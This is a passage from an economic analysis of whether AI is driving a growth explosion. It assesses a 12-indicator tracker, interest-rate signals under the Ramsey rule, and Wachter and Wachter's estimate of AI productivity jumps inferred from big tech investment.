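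The tracker had 12 indicators on 1 July 2026, and its overall verdict was that there was no decisive evidence of a transformation.

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
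| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |
| Contradictory | None |

The two strong readings are weaker evidence than they seem. Stanford compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so a trend that began decades ago can count as strong evidence just by continuing. Both of these indicators follow such trends.

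The two supply-chain measures are the most relevant to self-reproducing machines. They give the share of spending on a product that ultimately goes to capital instead of labour, including suppliers' labour. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any human work. Both measures are flat or slightly falling. But even 100% would not show whether the economy takes a month or ten years to copy itself.

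Interest rates have a similar limitation, since they can indicate that investors expect to be richer but give little information about how much richer. Suppose investors follow the Ramsey rule with a θ of 1 and see a 10% chance that consumption will rise an extra thousandfold before a 30-year bond pays out. The bond is then worth 10% less to them, which adds about 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield. If the possible rise were only tenfold, the yield would still go up by 0.31 points.

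### What AI investment implies

Wachter and Wachter infer growth from what technology companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022, and the paper's forecast for the four years from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion in total. If the companies are not wasting this money, they must believe that AI has become much more productive.

The calculation assumes that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year. Investment of $155 billion would then just maintain a stock of $620 billion. In the model, the amount of capital a company wants rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity jumps by a factor J, the companies have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it J-fold and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total investment is therefore

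2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + J − 1 + 0.75 × J)

which gives a J of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The paper divides each total by seven to get extra growth of 0.8, 2.8 and 8.3 percentage points a year. Compounding lowers the last figure to about 6.8. For comparison, AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

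Only the first jump comes from investment data. The 50% chances are an assumption, chosen to represent maximum uncertainty, and they account for most of the difference between 5% and 58%. Wachter and Wachter also acknowledge that spending reflects managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. The boom could be a bubble, or each company could be building for a market that only one of them can win. Their long-run estimate of about 7% growth a year comes from share prices, which reflect investors' beliefs and can be wrong in the same way.

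The model also allows at most one jump a year, so even if AI made up the whole economy, output could grow only about 2.7-fold in a year once capital had adjusted. A thousandfold rise would take seven jumps. More investment would imply a larger jump, but it would still reflect what companies expected to earn from the capital they were buying, not how fast later factories could copy themselves.

Better data would help detect an acceleration early, especially data on sectors that had already automated. In Hanson's illustration of a new phase with a 2.3-week doubling time, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its usual value in one year and by 6% in the next. Growth of 3% would become 3.01% and then 3.18%, a change too small to notice in national statistics, even though the new sector itself would be growing by a factor of millions each year. Data on that sector would show how fast it was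 growing, but not how fast it could eventually grow. If growth accelerated identically in two economies, then levelled off at a rate of 1 per year in one and 10 per year in the other, their statistics would be the same until the first stopped accelerating.
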